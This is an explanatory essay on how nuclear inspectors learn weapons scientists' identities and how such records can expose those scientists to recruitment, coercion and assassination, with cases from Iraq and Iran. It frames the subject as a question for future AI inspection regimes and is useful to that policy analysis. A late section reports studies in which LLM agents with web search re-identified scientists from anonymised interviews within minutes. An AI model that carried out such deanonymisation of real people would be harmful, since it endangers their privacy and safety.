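# Exposure of weapons scientists' identities through inspection records

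## How inspectors come to know scientists' names

Inspectors who check whether a country has a secret weapons programme need to find the people who would have worked in it, because those people would know what it did. The inspectors keep a record of who these people are and what each worked on. A foreign intelligence service could use the same record to recruit, pressure or kill a scientist. Iran has said since 2010 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped its enemies in this way. Anyone who writes inspection rules for advanced AI work will also have to decide whether to ask for researchers' names.

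### The inspectorates

The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its system of declarations, inspections and measurements is called safeguards. A Director General runs the staff, known as the Secretariat, and answers to a Board of Governors of 35 states. Under the IAEA's Statute, the full membership elects 22 of these states, and the outgoing Board picks the rest from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

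A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It does so by signing an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based on the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Iraq signed such an agreement but ran a large weapons programme in secret. The IAEA's Board responded with the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, a template for a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol tells the IAEA about more of its nuclear activities and opens more places to inspectors.

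Iraq came under a much harsher regime after the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, while an IAEA team dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM left in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, Squassoni (2003) gives totals of several thousand inspections of more than 1,000 facilities for the first period and 750 inspections of 550 sites for the second.

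### What ordinary safeguards require

Neither IAEA template requires a state to list its scientists. Under INFCIRC/153, which is about nuclear material, the state supplies a name and address for routine business at each facility and explains who in the organisation is responsible for accounting for the material. Paragraph 8 also limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs to do its job.

The Additional Protocol covers more research, but a state has to declare only the work and its location, and theoretical and basic research is exempt. A person's identity comes up in one provision, Article 2.b.(ii). If the IAEA thinks that a place outside a declared site may be connected with activities at the site, it can ask what happens there and which "person or entity" is doing it. The state must then make every reasonable effort to answer. The name of a company or an institute would presumably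 be enough.

Article 6 of the Protocol, which lists what inspectors may do when they visit, doesn't mention interviews either. It allows them to look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals and examine certain records. François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, noticed the omission but thought that interviews could rightly count as information-gathering under both agreements. Under U.S. law (22 USC 8122), no inspection under the Protocol may extend to "personnel data" unless the Protocol itself requires it.

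The IAEA's Statute appears to give inspectors broader access. Article XII grants them access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose job involves the items under safeguards. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008) that no safeguards agreement can override the Statute, but he admitted that in practice the Secretariat had not felt able to use this power. He also quoted the IAEA's September 2005 report on Iran, which listed access to individuals among the measures that went "beyond the formal requirements" of both agreements.

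Even on the broadest reading, Article XII lets an inspector meet a person but does not oblige the state to identify all the people involved. A warhead designer who works with computers and conventional explosives may also never handle anything under safeguards. To address this gap, Goldschmidt drafted a temporary protocol that would require a state already found in breach to identify the people and organisations that had done its nuclear fuel-cycle research since it joined the NPT. His inclusion of this requirement strongly suggests that the existing texts did not already impose it.

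In Iraq, by contrast, Security Council resolution 1441 of November 2002 entitled inspectors to the names of everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on the country's chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. The earlier terms, under resolution 687 of 1991, included access to any individual and any document. Jacques Baute, who took part in the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, called them "dream conditions for verification". In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American national laboratory, he added that no state would agree to such terms in a treaty unless forced to, for instance by a ceasefire resolution.

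### How names arrive all the same

Inspectors get the most routine names from the design information questionnaire that states give the IAEA for each nuclear facility. In the current version from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR's *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), the operator enters the titles and address of the people responsible for nuclear accountancy and for contact with the IAEA, and attaches organisation charts if possible. The form from the American regulator, the NRC (2024), has room for "names and/or titles". These people are managers and accountants at sites the state has already declared, so their names are of little use for finding a weapons designer. The IAEA discloses more about its own inspectors. Before an inspector can work in a country, the Director General must send its government the inspector's name, nationality, qualifications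 and grade, and the government may refuse the inspector.

Inspectors learn names through interviews, including those of people whom nobody would put on such a form. The IAEA Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) detailed the evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. According to the report, Iran announced a policy of full disclosure in October 2003 and began to make individuals available to inspectors. In 2007 IAEA staff interviewed a member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran to develop centrifuges. They also met a foreign explosives expert and confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002.

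Inspectors learn some names from documents they find. In January 2003, inspectors in Iraq found more than 2,000 pages on laser enrichment of uranium in a scientist's private home. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, acknowledged that intelligence from a government had helped them find the pages.

Inspectors also learn scientists' names from published papers. In 2008 Iran gave the IAEA a 2005 conference paper by two Iranian researchers on a type of fast detonator that has a few civilian uses but could also set off a nuclear weapon. The two had published a similar paper at an international conference later in 2005. In its 2011 report, the IAEA named the researchers' employers but not the researchers, though a reader could have found their names in the conference proceedings.

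In Iran's case, though, other governments were the richest source. The Statute encourages members to share whatever information they think would help the IAEA, and by 2011 more than ten states had shared information about Iran's suspected weapons work. One had provided over a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, videos and engineering drawings, which the IAEA called the "alleged studies documentation". Others sent procurement and financial records, and details of foreign travel by people said to have taken part. The IAEA's account of how the programme was managed, and by whom, came largely from this material.

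A government that had given the IAEA a scientist's name would not learn the name from an IAEA report, but it could learn that the name was right. The IAEA showed Iran the documentation in 2008, and Iran answered with a 117-page assessment that dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries. Yet Iran acknowledged that some of the information in the documentation was accurate, including names of people, and the IAEA reported this to its Board. The published account does not specify which names Iran acknowledged.

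The last route is a demand backed by the Security Council, which ordinary safeguards lack. Iraq produced a list of some 500 experts at the end of 2002. The Council never asked Iran for such a list, but resolution 1929 of 2010 required Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all "persons" the agency asked to see, as well as to sites, equipment and documents. This produced little, at least at first. According to the 2011 report, Iran had not engaged substantively with the IAEA on the subject since August 2008.

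### Why inspectors want people

Inspectors can use equipment to check that what a state has declared is correct, but it is much harder to establish that the declaration is complete. Iraq in the 1980s is the standard example. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors had access to four locations. According to Baute in the PNNL conversations, they came twice a year, in April and November, and Iraq could use the same buildings for something else between visits. Most of the other buildings were never inspected. The programme that came to light after the war had employed thousands of scientists, any of whom could have told an inspector that there was more to see.

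A program's staff can also remain after its buildings are gone. Iran had completely cleared one suspect site in Tehran, Lavisan-Shian, by early 2004. Member states told the IAEA that when senior officials halted the weapons work in late 2003, workers cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal their purpose. According to the same account, the staff stayed on to write up what their projects had achieved. After that, inspectors could learn less from visiting the buildings, so the people who had worked in them became more important.

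Inspectors also need people to help check documents from an intelligence service, which may be forged, as Iran insisted the thousand pages were, or genuine but misunderstood. The IAEA questioned the supplying state about its forensic checks and sources, then compared the pages with what it had heard from individuals who had been involved in relevant activities in Iran. The dates and technical content agreed, which was one of its reasons for judging the information credible overall. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the witnesses and the documents share a source. The IAEA described its sources as independent, but outsiders cannot check this.

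Witnesses sometimes disclose something new. The member of the smuggling network told the IAEA in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive, and the details made the agency worry that the information went beyond what the network had sold to Libya. The most valuable such witness in Iraq was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who defected in 1995 with inside knowledge of the weapons programmes. The regime later lured him home, and he was dead soon afterwards. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, thought the inspectors could quickly have accounted for everything if they had had 100 American residence permits to hand out.

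He may have been too hopeful. A witness who wants a visa has a reason to say interesting things, and Squassoni noted that after the invasion critics increasingly questioned the accuracy of the defectors' stories. One of the main complaints of the UNSCOM years was that Iraqi "minders" sat in on the interviews, which gave witnesses who had to stay behind a reason to say little.

### Who reads the record

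Within the IAEA, a name obtained through safeguards is open only to staff who need it for their work. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to pass safeguards information to any state, organisation or person, except that the Board of Governors may receive specific information to the extent that the IAEA's task requires. Because the governors are diplomats, information given to the Board reaches 35 governments, some of which may be the inspected state's enemies.

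If inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, more people learn about it. The inspectors report to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Board must then report the breach to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Goldschmidt pointed out that the Statute sets no deadline for this report. The Board declared Iran in breach in September 2005 and sent the matter to the Security Council in February 2006.

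UN inspectorates had shorter and less formal channels. UNSCOM drew on weapons experts from member countries. Iraq complained that some inspectors were gathering intelligence, in some cases to help aim air strikes, and some of these claims turned out to be true. UNMOVIC therefore hired its inspectors as UN employees and had governments pass their intelligence through one senior official. Critics objected that national agencies would now get less information in return and so would have less reason to share, which suggests that the agencies had previously shared intelligence partly in exchange for information.

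The IAEA's 2011 report on Iran, dated 8 November and marked "For official use only", went to the Board and the Security Council in parallel. The Director General had already said that he wanted all member states to be fully informed. The annex named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, as executive officer of the AMAD Plan, the project under which Iran was said to have worked on a weapon. It also listed his later posts up to February 2011, when, according to one member state, he moved his office to a new site, which the report named. On 18 November the Board lifted the restriction and made the report public.

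## What it means to expose a scientist

After the Board of Governors released the November 2011 report, anyone could read about Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's role and his change of office. It is hard to say how much danger this added, because one government already knew about the move and had told the IAEA.

A scientist is exposed when an adversary learns more about their identity, role, importance or whereabouts. The adversary is usually a foreign intelligence service, but it can also be an armed group or the scientist's own government.

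### What an adversary can learn

An adversary can learn that a person exists, what they do, how important they are, where to reach them, and whether a suspicion about them is correct. One record rarely gives all of this. A staff directory may list thousands of names without indicating who matters, and an organisation chart may show which posts are important but leave out the names of the people in them. A conference paper gives a name, an employer and a speciality, though its author may have no part in any secret work. If inspectors ask to interview an engineer, anyone who hears of the request learns that the inspectors think the engineer is worth interviewing.

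Israel worked through several of these steps before it attacked Iran in June 2025. According to L'Orient Today, which drew on a Washington Post investigation, Israeli intelligence listed the 100 most prominent nuclear scientists in Iran and then cut the list to about a dozen. The Post's article, reposted by Jewish World Review as *Operation Narnia details*, adds that analysts drew on decades of espionage to compile dossiers on each man's work, movements and home. A list of names alone from an inspectorate could have helped Israel identify the 100 scientists, but not track their movements or find their homes.

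In PBS's *Strike on Iran*, a documentary linked to the same investigation, Eric Rich of the Post asked whether Israel had chosen the scientists for their general expertise or for their work on a specific project. Outsiders can often judge expertise from a person's papers and titles, but they usually need an inside source to learn who works on which secret project. An inspectorate's files could be such a source.

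### How the information gets out

The IAEA's 2011 report left the agency in three ways within ten days. First, the Director General lawfully reported it to the Board and the Security Council. Within about a day, the restricted text had leaked and was on the website of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank headed by the former inspector David Albright. The leak bypassed the IAEA, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, as translated by Worldcrunch. The Board then published the report by lifting the restriction.

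Hackers can expose scientists without an insider's help. In November 2012 a group with the Farsi name Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. The agency said the hackers had taken them from an old server it had shut down some time before (DW, *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012). The group wanted the experts to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. According to RFE/RL, it also threatened to publish more personal information if the killing of Iranians linked to their country's nuclear programme continued.

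Iran's central complaint against the IAEA is about deliberate passing, in which an official knowingly gives a name to a government that has no right to it. Deliberate passing differs from a leak in who receives the information and why, but outsiders can have trouble telling the two apart because someone with access hands over the information in both cases.

If the same adversary ends up with the same facts, how it got them makes no difference to the scientist. It does matter for deciding whom to blame and what to fix. Better computer security might have stopped Parastoo, but it cannot stop an adversary that sits on the Board from receiving the report lawfully.

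### Marginal exposure

Marginal exposure is the exposure that one record adds to what the adversary already knows or could easily find out. It equals a person's risk with the record minus their risk without it.

An imaginary institute has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom lead secret weapons work. An adversary wants to find these leaders and can investigate 100 people. If it has no information about the employees and picks at random, each leader has a 5% chance of being investigated, and the adversary can expect to find two of the 40.

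Suppose the institute's government gives inspectors a personnel declaration listing 400 people, including all 40 leaders, and the adversary obtains it. If the adversary investigates 100 people chosen at random from the list, each leader's chance of being investigated rises to 25%. If the list also gives roles, the adversary can investigate all 40 leaders.

| What the adversary has | Each leader's chance of investigation | Marginal exposure from the list |
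|---|---|---|
| No information beyond the 2,000 employees | 5% | None |
| A list of 400 that includes the leaders | 25% | 20 percentage points |
| A list that gives roles | 100% | 95 percentage points |
| Open sources that narrow the field to 100, including the leaders | 100% | None |
| The same open sources and either list | 100% | 0 percentage points |

The last two rows show why the adversary's initial number of candidates matters. If published papers and press reports have already narrowed the field to 100 people, the adversary can investigate them all, and the list does not help identify the scientists. The same may be true of AI researchers who publish under their own names.

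The list also changes the risk for other employees. Of the 400 people on it, 360 lead nothing, but their chance of investigation also rises from 5% to 25%, while the chance for the 1,600 people left off drops to zero. A list with roles is much worse for the leaders but slightly better for their colleagues. If the adversary investigates the 40 leaders and chooses its remaining 60 targets at random from the other 1,960 employees, each of those employees has about a 3% chance of being investigated.

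The arithmetic is simplified. It covers investigations, not attacks, and an adversary that has identified a leader may still be unable to reach them. The adversary is also unlikely to stop at 100 investigations, because a good list makes each one more likely to succeed. Real adversaries don't choose whom to investigate at random, and lists go out of date.

"Adds nothing to identification" also leaves open whether a list reveals people's roles. An adversary with 100 names from open sources still has to work out which 40 are the leaders. With a list that included roles, it would know immediately and avoid 60 investigations.

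The biggest practical difficulty is that an inspectorate doesn't know what information the adversary already has. Open sources are a poor guide because they cover people unevenly. In its account of the scientists Israel targeted in June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security studied 19 people. It found considerable information about the eleven listed by Israel's armed forces and very little about the other eight, who were listed by Iranian media. A personnel declaration would probably have added little to what was publicly known about the eleven, but might have added a lot about the eight.

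### A list that confirms a guess

Suppose that the adversary already has its eye on one man at the institute and thinks it 50% likely that he is a leader. It then finds him on the list of 400, which gives no roles. All 40 leaders are on that list, but only 360 of the other 1,960 employees, or about 18%. A leader is therefore about 5.4 times as likely to be on it as anyone else, and by Bayes' rule the adversary should now be about 84% sure of him. (This assumes that, if he is not a leader, he was no likelier than his colleagues to be listed.)

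A list can expose a scientist whose name an adversary already knew, because it can strengthen the adversary's suspicion of him. If the adversary acts only on suspicions it holds with 80% confidence, a list that raises its confidence to that level puts him in danger. Iran acknowledged in 2008 that some of the names in the IAEA's documentation were accurate, which could have had a similar effect, at least for names the supplying government had been unsure of.

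### A list with a false name

Clerical errors, bad intelligence, or a government trying to hide the real leaders can put an uninvolved person on a list. If the institute's government listed a junior chemist in a leader's role, the adversary would certainly investigate the chemist but probably not the leader.

This is still exposure, even though the adversary now knows less about the secret work than it thinks. It has learned some true things about the chemist, such as the name and employer, and is wrong only about the role. The calculation of marginal exposure still applies, because the chemist's risk has risen from 5% to 100%, even though a mistake caused the rise.

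### Harmless details that identify someone when joined

Re-identification means working out who an unnamed person is from a description of their work, employer or career. Often it takes a combination of details to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postal code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population.

Scientists are especially easy to single out because their fields are small. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, issued a press release about an alleged research fraud in Greece. It left out the lead scientist's name but described her as a young Greek woman whose father worked at the university, and it gave the size of the grant (about €1.1 million) and the agency that had awarded it. A German science journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter.

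A lower court decided that this didn't count, because the journalist had outside knowledge that an average reader lacks. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*. It held that a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. People in her field could have recognised her from the details taken together. Anyone else could have looked through the 70 or so Greek projects on the funding agency's website, and an accusation of fraud gave journalists a reason to do so.

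The case went back to the lower court, which awarded her €50,000 in October 2025. Wahl (2025) reports in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* that the court found OLAF had not needed to publish the personal details, apart from the size of the grant, to inform the public about its work. Greek courts had cleared her of all the charges. The ruling concerns EU institutions and not the IAEA, but inspection reports are also read by specialists who know the field and by people with a strong reason to search.

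### The foreign expert of 2011

In paragraph 44 of the annex to its 2011 report, the IAEA described the foreign explosives expert its staff had met, without naming him. It had strong indications that his work had helped Iran develop a kind of high-explosive detonation system that can be used in a nuclear weapon. A member state had told the IAEA that he had spent much of his career working on this technology in his home country's nuclear weapon programme. He had ostensibly gone to Iran to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions, and had also lectured there on explosion physics. Five paragraphs later, the IAEA said it had used one of his publications to check the design of an explosives chamber.

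The press named the scientist two days before the IAEA issued its report on Tuesday 8 November 2011. Albright had identified him the week before in a private briefing for intelligence professionals, and the Washington Post obtained the slides. Warrick's article in the Post, *Iran on brink of nuclear capability, report says*, printed his name with details from two officials who had access to the IAEA's confidential files. A wire story, *Iran mastered critical steps to build nuke* (2011), dates the article to late on Sunday 6 November.

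By Thursday 10 November, Kommersant had tracked down the expert, who was 76, and published his denial, according to Al Arabiya's *Soviet scientist denies helping Iran to develop atomic bomb*. Three days later, Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011) named him too in *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System*, based on other IAEA documents they had seen. They added that a German newspaper had described him, also without naming him, as early as February 2010. All this happened before the Board made the report public on 18 November.

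So nobody had to work out the expert's identity from paragraph 44. The blog Phronesisaical (2011) pointed out at the time that Warrick had linked the name to the unnamed expert. Others overlooked this, including Kommersant, which wrongly told its readers that the name was in the IAEA's document.

A careful reader could probably have identified the expert from the description alone, since few people have helped to pioneer nanodiamonds at a nuclear weapons laboratory and then worked in Iran. Mark Gorwitz, a co-author of the think tank's report, later pieced together much of the expert's career from published papers. But he started from the name, which makes the search far easier, so his success doesn't show that the description would have been enough.

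The paragraph can have done little to help several governments identify the man. Albright told RFE/RL that his identity was an open secret among diplomats and experts close to the IAEA, and a former employer told Kommersant that American officials and the IAEA had been asking about him for years. But by the middle of the week, the report had confirmed to anyone who had read the Post on Sunday that the IAEA had met such a man, had verified his years in Iran and took the suspicion seriously. Albright thought that the agency had "in essence" named him. He also thought that the expert would risk arrest under Russia's security laws if he admitted to passing on weapons knowledge, so the government he had to fear was possibly Russia's.

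Nobody seriously disputed that the press had identified the right man, but his role was disputed. Gareth Porter, writing for Common Dreams (2011), argued that he had worked only on nanodiamonds and that the member state had assumed the rest from the name of his laboratory. Gorwitz replied that the expert's group had studied inward-moving explosions and ways of measuring them, which were vital to Soviet weapons. The expert told RFE/RL that he had taught Iranians to make diamonds and nothing more, but according to Albright and colleagues, he had earlier told the IAEA that he could not exclude other uses of what he taught. Readers who saw his name that week would have learned who he was but could not have known whether the suspicion was correct.

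### How cheap re-identification has become

Matching a technical description to a person used to take an expert in the field. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found 24 interviews in which the scientist discussed published work. Li used AI agents with web search to trace six of them to the publication. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

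Anthropic answered that the participants had consented to publication and that the removals were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six matches from the same interviews, based on technical descriptions and hints about a person's role that remained after names, advisers and publication titles were removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an agent offered names for 11 of 33 scientists, and two of the names partly conflicted with the interviews. None of these researchers could be sure of their success rate, because they had no list of the true identities.

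In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people whose identities they knew. The five best model set-ups each identified 47 to 48% of them. Wen and Li then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that the models had been able to identify. At least one model could still identify the person in 85% of that sample.

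The models also produced many false names. Only 18 to 45% of the identifications offered by six of the strongest set-ups were correct. When Wen and Li counted only the answers the models had marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97% were correct. An adversary with such a tool would mostly pursue the wrong people unless they acted only on the high-confidence answers.

If these results carry over to inspection reports, leaving out a name protects a scientist less than it did in 2011. They may not carry over fully, because Wen and Li took their subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves to the public, and kept only those with a working web page. A search engine has much less to match for a weapons engineer who has never published, so leaving out the name probably still protects that engineer more than it protects a colleague with many papers.

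## How names are used for recruitment, coercion and attack

A foreign intelligence service that knows a weapons scientist's name can try to recruit, threaten or kill him, but it needs more than the name to do so. To recruit him, it has to know what would persuade him to leave. To blackmail him, it has to know what he is afraid of losing, and to attack him, it has to know where he is. In each case it also needs some idea of his role, or it may spend a lot of effort on someone unimportant.

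### Recruitment

In 2005 the CIA began a secret programme, called "the Brain Drain" by its officials, to persuade important people in Iran's nuclear programme to defect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect* (2007), which revealed the operation, the agency listed dozens of possible defectors, chosen by whose removal would do most to slow or stop Iran's progress. A personnel declaration would be far more useful for making such a list if it included people's roles.

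The CIA then had to reach these people without alerting Iran. It worked through contacts inside the country, with up to three people between the agency and the scientist. White House officials wanted to spread the word widely that the United States would help Iranians leave. The CIA kept the effort narrow, since it assumed that Iran was already watching its key nuclear officials and that some would-be defectors might be decoys. Exposure can therefore make a scientist harder to recruit, because his government has a reason to watch him more closely if it learns that outsiders have noticed him.

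The CIA also used scientific conferences to meet Iranian scientists, according to the journalist Daniel Golden's book *Spy Schools*. It secretly paid for conferences outside Iran, at $500,000 to $2 million each, on civilian subjects that matched the research of the scientist it wanted to meet. Iran sometimes let its scientists attend such events under guard. Most of these scientists also had university posts, so an outsider could presumably learn their research interests from their papers. CIA officers relied on intelligence files and people close to a scientist to learn about his family, health and private worries, which an inspectorate has little reason to record.

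By late 2007, fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that none had been essential to the programme or could describe all of it. A former official who had worked on the operation said it had still slowed Iran down, and a former intelligence officer told Golden much the same. Both men knew the operation well, but neither was a neutral judge.

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, disappeared in 2009 while on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. Conflicting videos about his whereabouts appeared, and a year later he walked into the Pakistani embassy in Washington and said American officials had abducted him, according to PBS's *Nuclear scientist in Iran executed for treason* (2016). He flew home in July 2010. Iran detained him and convicted him of spying for the United States, and the judiciary confirmed his execution in August 2016, according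 to Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S.* (2016). Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016) reported that his mother said he had not had a fair judicial process.

It is still unclear whether Amiri defected or the CIA took him against his will. An AFP story in Asharq Al-Awsat linked him to the Brain Drain and mentioned reports that he might have told the Americans about a secret enrichment site near Qom. In the same story, Paul Pillar, a CIA veteran, warned against assuming that any one person makes much difference. None of these accounts explains how the CIA first identified Amiri or mentions an inspection record.

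Being on a foreign list was very different for former Soviet weapons scientists. Many lost most of their income when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Western governments worried that they would sell their skills abroad. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried and failed to hire Russian nuclear scientists, according to the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024).

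In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. Tens of thousands of scientists took part. To be paid, they had to join a specific project and declare their weapons background, so the funding governments collected the sort of information that the CIA later wanted about Iranians. But the scientists volunteered, and their own government had to agree to each project, so contact with foreigners was not treason.

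When being on a list brings income, some people who don't belong there will want to be on it. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined a related American programme and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it checked had never claimed any weapons experience. A list that puts people in danger is probably incomplete, because a government will be tempted to leave out the people who matter most.

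The protection also depended on good relations between the governments. Russia left the ISTC in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan, but the sponsors presumably kept what they had learned about Russia's scientists.

### Coercion

The CIA's offers to Iranian scientists sometimes came with a threat. Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, told David Kirkpatrick of The New Yorker that he used to promise a scientist and his family a comfortable new life in America, and warn him that he would be assassinated if he refused. Kirkpatrick found no evidence that the United States had killed any of these scientists. A former senior official told him that this hadn't mattered as long as the scientists believed the threat, and Israel's killings of their colleagues made it easy to believe. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* reproduces long extracts from Kirkpatrick's article.

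Other former officials told Kirkpatrick that the CIA sometimes gave Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, information that helped it find and kill a scientist. If they were right, a file that the CIA opened to recruit a scientist could later help the Mossad kill him. A scientist who turned the CIA down might then have been in more danger than one it had never heard of.

Kirkpatrick reported that three-quarters of the scientists Chalker approached eventually agreed to cooperate. That is hard to reconcile with the handful of defections reported in 2007, unless most of them came later or helped without leaving Iran. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* notes that Chalker was talking in order to repair his reputation, though it credits Kirkpatrick with corroborating the main parts of the story.

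Foreign services have also made threats short of killing. Secor (2020), in *The Man Who Refused to Spy*, described an Iranian scientist who suffered badly for refusing to become an FBI informant. Golden explained that the CIA gains leverage over foreign academics who have unknowingly taken its money, because disclosure could end their careers or even get them killed at home. To make this threat, the CIA has to know about the payment and how the academic's government would react.

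Threatening a whole workforce takes much less information, because scientists who read the threat know whether it applies to them even if the sender doesn't know their names. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that during the June 2025 war, Israel used social media to warn a large group of Iranian scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons.

A scientist's own government already employs him, knows where his relatives live and can usually stop him from travelling. It learns nothing from a personnel declaration, because it wrote the declaration. But it may not know whether he has told the inspectors anything, so the records most likely to endanger him at home are notes of a private interview, or a report that repeats something only he could have said. Iraq's government learned what its scientists told inspectors by having minders sit in on interviews.

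A government can also use a scientist's relatives to control him after he has left. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016), summarising a Guardian report, noted that nobody had established whether Amiri went home willingly or because of threats to his family. This danger may be one reason the CIA, according to Golden, went to great lengths to bring out defectors' wives and children as well.

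Some restrictions are meant to protect the scientist. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, after the killings of June 2025 Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to secure villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities. The scientists in the villas are safer from Israel, but they have lost much of their freedom and would find it very hard to speak to an inspector in private.

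### Attack

Israel ran an early campaign against weapons scientists in the 1960s, when German specialists were building rockets for Egypt. *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022) describes the campaign using a 184-page internal history that the Mossad wrote in 1982 and has since released. Egypt surprised Israel by showing surface-to-surface missiles in a parade. Egypt couldn't build the missiles without foreign experts, most of them German, so the Mossad set out to remove the experts. It arranged job offers for them at home, frightened them and tried to injure or kill them. Some of the attacks wounded secretaries or laboratory assistants instead.

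The Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says* relayed a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that Yitzhak Shamir, later prime minister, ran a team that twice tried and failed to kill a former Nazi rocket scientist.

The Mossad had plenty of information about the Germans, but Israel was much less sure how important they were. Mossad agents read their mail, photographed office files and won over a security officer who guarded the Germans. Within several weeks the agents collected 30,000 pages, which analysts struggled to digest. The Mossad, which had no assessment staff at the time, took an alarmist view, while the defence ministry's research experts were calmer. Most of the targets turned out to be ordinary engineers and technicians, and the Mossad's own historian concluded that the affair may have been blown out of proportion. An accurate account of each man's work might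 have corrected that mistake in a way that even a complete list of names could not.

An attacker also needs to know where a person is, and this information goes out of date faster than a name or a job title. ProPublica reported that in June 2025 Israeli operatives had worked out for themselves where the scientists were sleeping. An inspection report may mention a person's workplace, as the IAEA's did for Fakhrizadeh, but it doesn't record their daily movements.

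### Whether a weapons scientist is a lawful target

In wartime, a scientist's role may also determine whether an enemy can lawfully kill him. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, unrelated to the IAEA's Additional Protocol, forbids attacks on civilians except while they "take a direct part in hostilities". Neither Israel nor Iran has joined it, but lawyers widely accept that this rule binds all states under customary law. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces doesn't have this protection.

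The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance in 2009 on what counts as direct participation in hostilities. A civilian's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The act must also cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

Lawyers disagree mainly about the requirement of direct cause. The ICRC interprets it as a single causal step, and gives scientific research and weapons design as examples of work that normally doesn't meet it. But according to a footnote in its guidance, some of the experts it consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

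Michael Schmitt, one of those experts, made the case for a looser test in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He would ask how advanced the weapons programme is, whether the scientist belongs to it or merely does research useful to it, and how much the programme depends on his work. In his view, helping to build a nuclear weapon can be direct participation, because the weapon would change the enemy's military decisions even if nobody used it. Schmitt said he lacked the facts to judge the Israeli strikes of June 2025 but leaned towards thinking them lawful.

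He compared weapons scientists with people who assemble roadside bombs. The experts with military experience had refused to accept that such people were safe from attack whenever they were away from the workshop. The comparison is weakened because the argument about roadside bombs relied partly on their being built close to where others would soon use them, and an unfinished nuclear warhead is a long way from use.

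The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026) sets out Israel's official case, which is close to the ICRC's footnote. It argues that the nuclear scientists at SPND, a research organisation of Iran's defence ministry, had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were using it to have a pivotal effect on the conflict's outcome. It classes some of the other scientists Israel killed as members of the armed forces.

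Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann reach the opposite conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They accept that Fakhrizadeh had worked as a member of the armed forces or something similar, but find no confirmation that the scientists killed in 2025 did. They regard those scientists as civilians and any deliberate attack on them as a war crime. Zarneshan, in *ترور هدفمند دانشمندان هسته‌ای در حملة اسرائیل علیه ایران*, a Persian article on the killings, calls Israel's reading of the law expansive and one-sided. Zarneshan adds that the IAEA had repeatedly said it had no conclusive evidence that Iran was diverting nuclear material to military use.

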